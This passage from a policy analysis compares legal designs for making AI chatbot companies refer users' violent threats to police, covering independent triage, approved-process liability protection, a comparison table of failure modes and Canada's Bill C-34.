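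Supervised self-regulation has drawbacks that its supporters sometimes overlook. The regulator has to understand each company's rules, which is much more work than enforcing a single rule for everyone. It may approve a bad threshold, and the company can then cite the approval as a defence. Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against a timid or friendly regulator by giving public interest groups the same information it has, which is hard to do when the evidence is somebody's private conversation. The groups could examine the rules and the audit results, but probably not the case files.

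### Send threats to experts before the police

Two weeks after the attack, Bélisle-Pipon proposed a digital safety commission that would receive seriously worrying cases from AI companies and pass them to trained threat assessors. Bill C-34 would create a body with almost the same name, but it would advise companies on when to call the police and would not assess individual users. Van Dort's tipline and panel of experts would work much like Bélisle-Pipon's commission.

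A company would send the conversation and the account details to an assessor. The assessor could ask for earlier messages, check whether another company had reported the same person and, if the law allowed it, consult police records. The assessor would then pass the case to the police, arrange other help, or close it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an assessor might have read the chats alongside the police's records of the shooter. Threats of an attack within hours would need to go straight to the police, because an assessment may take a day.

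Diab compares the idea to Canada's financial intelligence agency, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides which ones to pass on. He accepts that such a body could reduce needless reports and make someone accountable for the decision. But he objects that companies would still have to scan and interpret millions of private conversations to find the cases, and that the assessors would still be reading fragments. The second objection is somewhat weaker if assessors can look at other records, but that makes the intrusion worse.

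In the worked example of a billion users and 100 attackers, the company's loose review passed on about 94 attackers and 10,000 harmless people. Suppose triage assessors then sent the police 90 percent of those attackers and 10 percent of the harmless people. The police would hear about 85 attackers and 1,000 harmless people, compared with 79 and 1,000 when the company reviewed cases more strictly and reported them directly. Triage would therefore bring about six more attackers to police attention for the same number of false alarms, but only if the assessors were fairly good at telling attackers from harmless people. A public body would also have read the private conversations of another 9,000 harmless people.

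Staffing would be manageable under those assumptions. At five hours a case, 10,094 cases would require about 32 full-time assessors. If companies sent every flag without reviewing it, as Van Dort's proposal would allow, assessing them at that rate would require more than 3,000 assessors.

### Protect companies that follow an approved process

A legislature can also reward companies for adopting good escalation rules by shielding those that follow the rules from lawsuits. California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind for AI safety in general. Under the original proposal, as the law firm Pillsbury described it, private organizations would certify AI developers, audit how they handled risk and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. A certified developer would have a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless it had engaged in intentional misconduct.

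Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. According to the California State Senate, it creates a voluntary framework in which independent organizations assess AI systems and models. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua reports that audits under both laws assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California does not require companies to refer threats, so an auditor could complete such an audit without reviewing any referrals.

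For referrals, legal protection would mainly address defensive reporting. If victims could not sue a company that had followed approved rules, it would have no legal reason to report more than those rules required. But victims would lose a way to get compensation and the documents that lawsuits bring out, and companies could easily come to treat the approved rules as the most they need to do, as defenders of flexibility fear.

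The exception for intentional misconduct would also be too narrow here. If the protection had applied to the Tumbler Ridge suits and certification had covered OpenAI's referral process, the plaintiffs would have had to prove far more than carelessness. A better condition would remove the protection whenever a company departed from its approved process, including when a manager overruled a reviewer without recording why.

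### Six designs against five failures

The Tumbler Ridge case may have involved as many as four failures: the threshold was set in the wrong place, managers overruled a sound recommendation (which the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies), a banned user returned, and there was no outside scrutiny. The table adds a fifth, too many reports, which is the failure a reform is most likely to cause.

| Design | Wrong threshold | Good recommendation overruled | Banned user returns | No outside scrutiny | Too many reports |
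|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company may correct it | No remedy | Depends on the company | Not addressed | Low risk, until the company fears lawsuits |
| Transparency duty alone | Critics can see it but not change it | Hidden unless companies must count such cases | Hidden unless companies must count returns | Partly addressed | Little added risk |
| Supervised self-regulation | Regulator can reject it | Regulator hears of it and can investigate | Regulator can require and test detection | Addressed | Auditors can object |
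| Independent triage | Remains, unless the law says which cases companies must send | Managers lose the final say on cases the company sends | Experts could link accounts, including at rival companies | Addressed only for cases sent | Fewer reach the police, but the state reads more chats |
| Legal protection for an approved process | As good or bad as the approved process | Company could lose its protection | Helps only if the process covers it | Depends on who approves and audits | Less defensive reporting |
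| Fixed reporting duty | Legislature sets it, and is slow to correct it | Unlawful if the threat meets the legal test | Not addressed | Only if someone investigates | High risk if fines punish only missed reports |

Most proposals overlook banned users who return with a new account. Neither a duty to report credible threats nor a published reporting threshold helps when nobody has noticed the second account. The company's technical knowledge matters most here, since outsiders do not know which signs connect two accounts. But a regulator can test how well a company keeps banned users out without knowing how it detects them. Its staff could open accounts, get them banned for violent messages, try to return in the ways an ordinary teenager might, and record how often they succeed.

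Supervised self-regulation does best in the table, but its entries assume a competent regulator that reads the files. The Federal Aviation Administration had ample legal power when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but it lacked the crucial facts. With a weak regulator, supervised self-regulation would differ little from a transparency duty, except that a bad reporting threshold would have the regulator's approval.

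The designs also work better together than they appear to in the table. A legislature could require companies to refer a user to the police when staff conclude that the user has an explicit plan to kill. Approved rules could cover less certain cases, with triage for those that reviewers cannot resolve. The Ohio man has a rifle and a grievance, and he has shown an interest in the morning shift, but he has never said he will shoot anyone. His case would go to an assessor, who could learn whether the police already knew him. If he then wrote that he would shoot people on Monday, the company would have to call the police itself.

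That arrangement keeps room for judgement where it is useful, but stops the company from deciding alone how much danger other people must accept. It would be expensive, so a country with few AI users might reasonably settle for publication and a good audit.

### How much can a law leave for later?

Flexible rules require someone to fill in the details after the law passes. Geist (2026), in *The Law to Be Named Later*, counts 19 decisions that Bill C-34 leaves to the cabinet and 31 powers for the Commission to make regulations. For example, the cabinet could exempt some kinds of AI system from the law, and the Commission could add to the list of harmful behaviour that chatbots must avoid.

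The Commission does not yet exist. Once the cabinet named a chair, that person could exercise all of the Commission's powers alone until two more members took office. The Commission would have to publish its proposed regulations for comment. Geist expects all this to take years. Maanit Zemel, a Toronto internet lawyer, told the magazine Canadian Lawyer that the bill offers "fragments of a plan to maybe do something in the future" (*Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids from social*).

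Some of this delay is necessary to do the work properly. Parliament cannot sensibly list the words that should worry a reviewer, and a list in a statute would soon be out of date. A regulator that consults the police and the Privacy Commissioner may well write better advice than ministers would have in the weeks after a massacre.

The criticism is stronger when it concerns who decides. Under the bill, the Commission would recommend a referral threshold and companies could accept or ignore it, so Parliament would never decide how much danger justifies a call to the police or whether a manager may secretly overrule an investigator. Legislators can make these choices about power and acceptable risk without knowing how ChatGPT works. The regulator can later set the signals that reviewers look for, the deadlines for urgent changes and the format of the records.

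Parliament can still change the bill. Laidlaw has asked the House of Commons committee to name the subjects that social media companies' safety plans must cover, so that companies know what to include before they write the plans. A similar amendment could require chatbot companies to have referral criteria, submit them for approval and report overruled recommendations. Miller has said repeatedly that he is "open to amendments", though MediaPolicy.ca says ministers always say this and rarely mean it.
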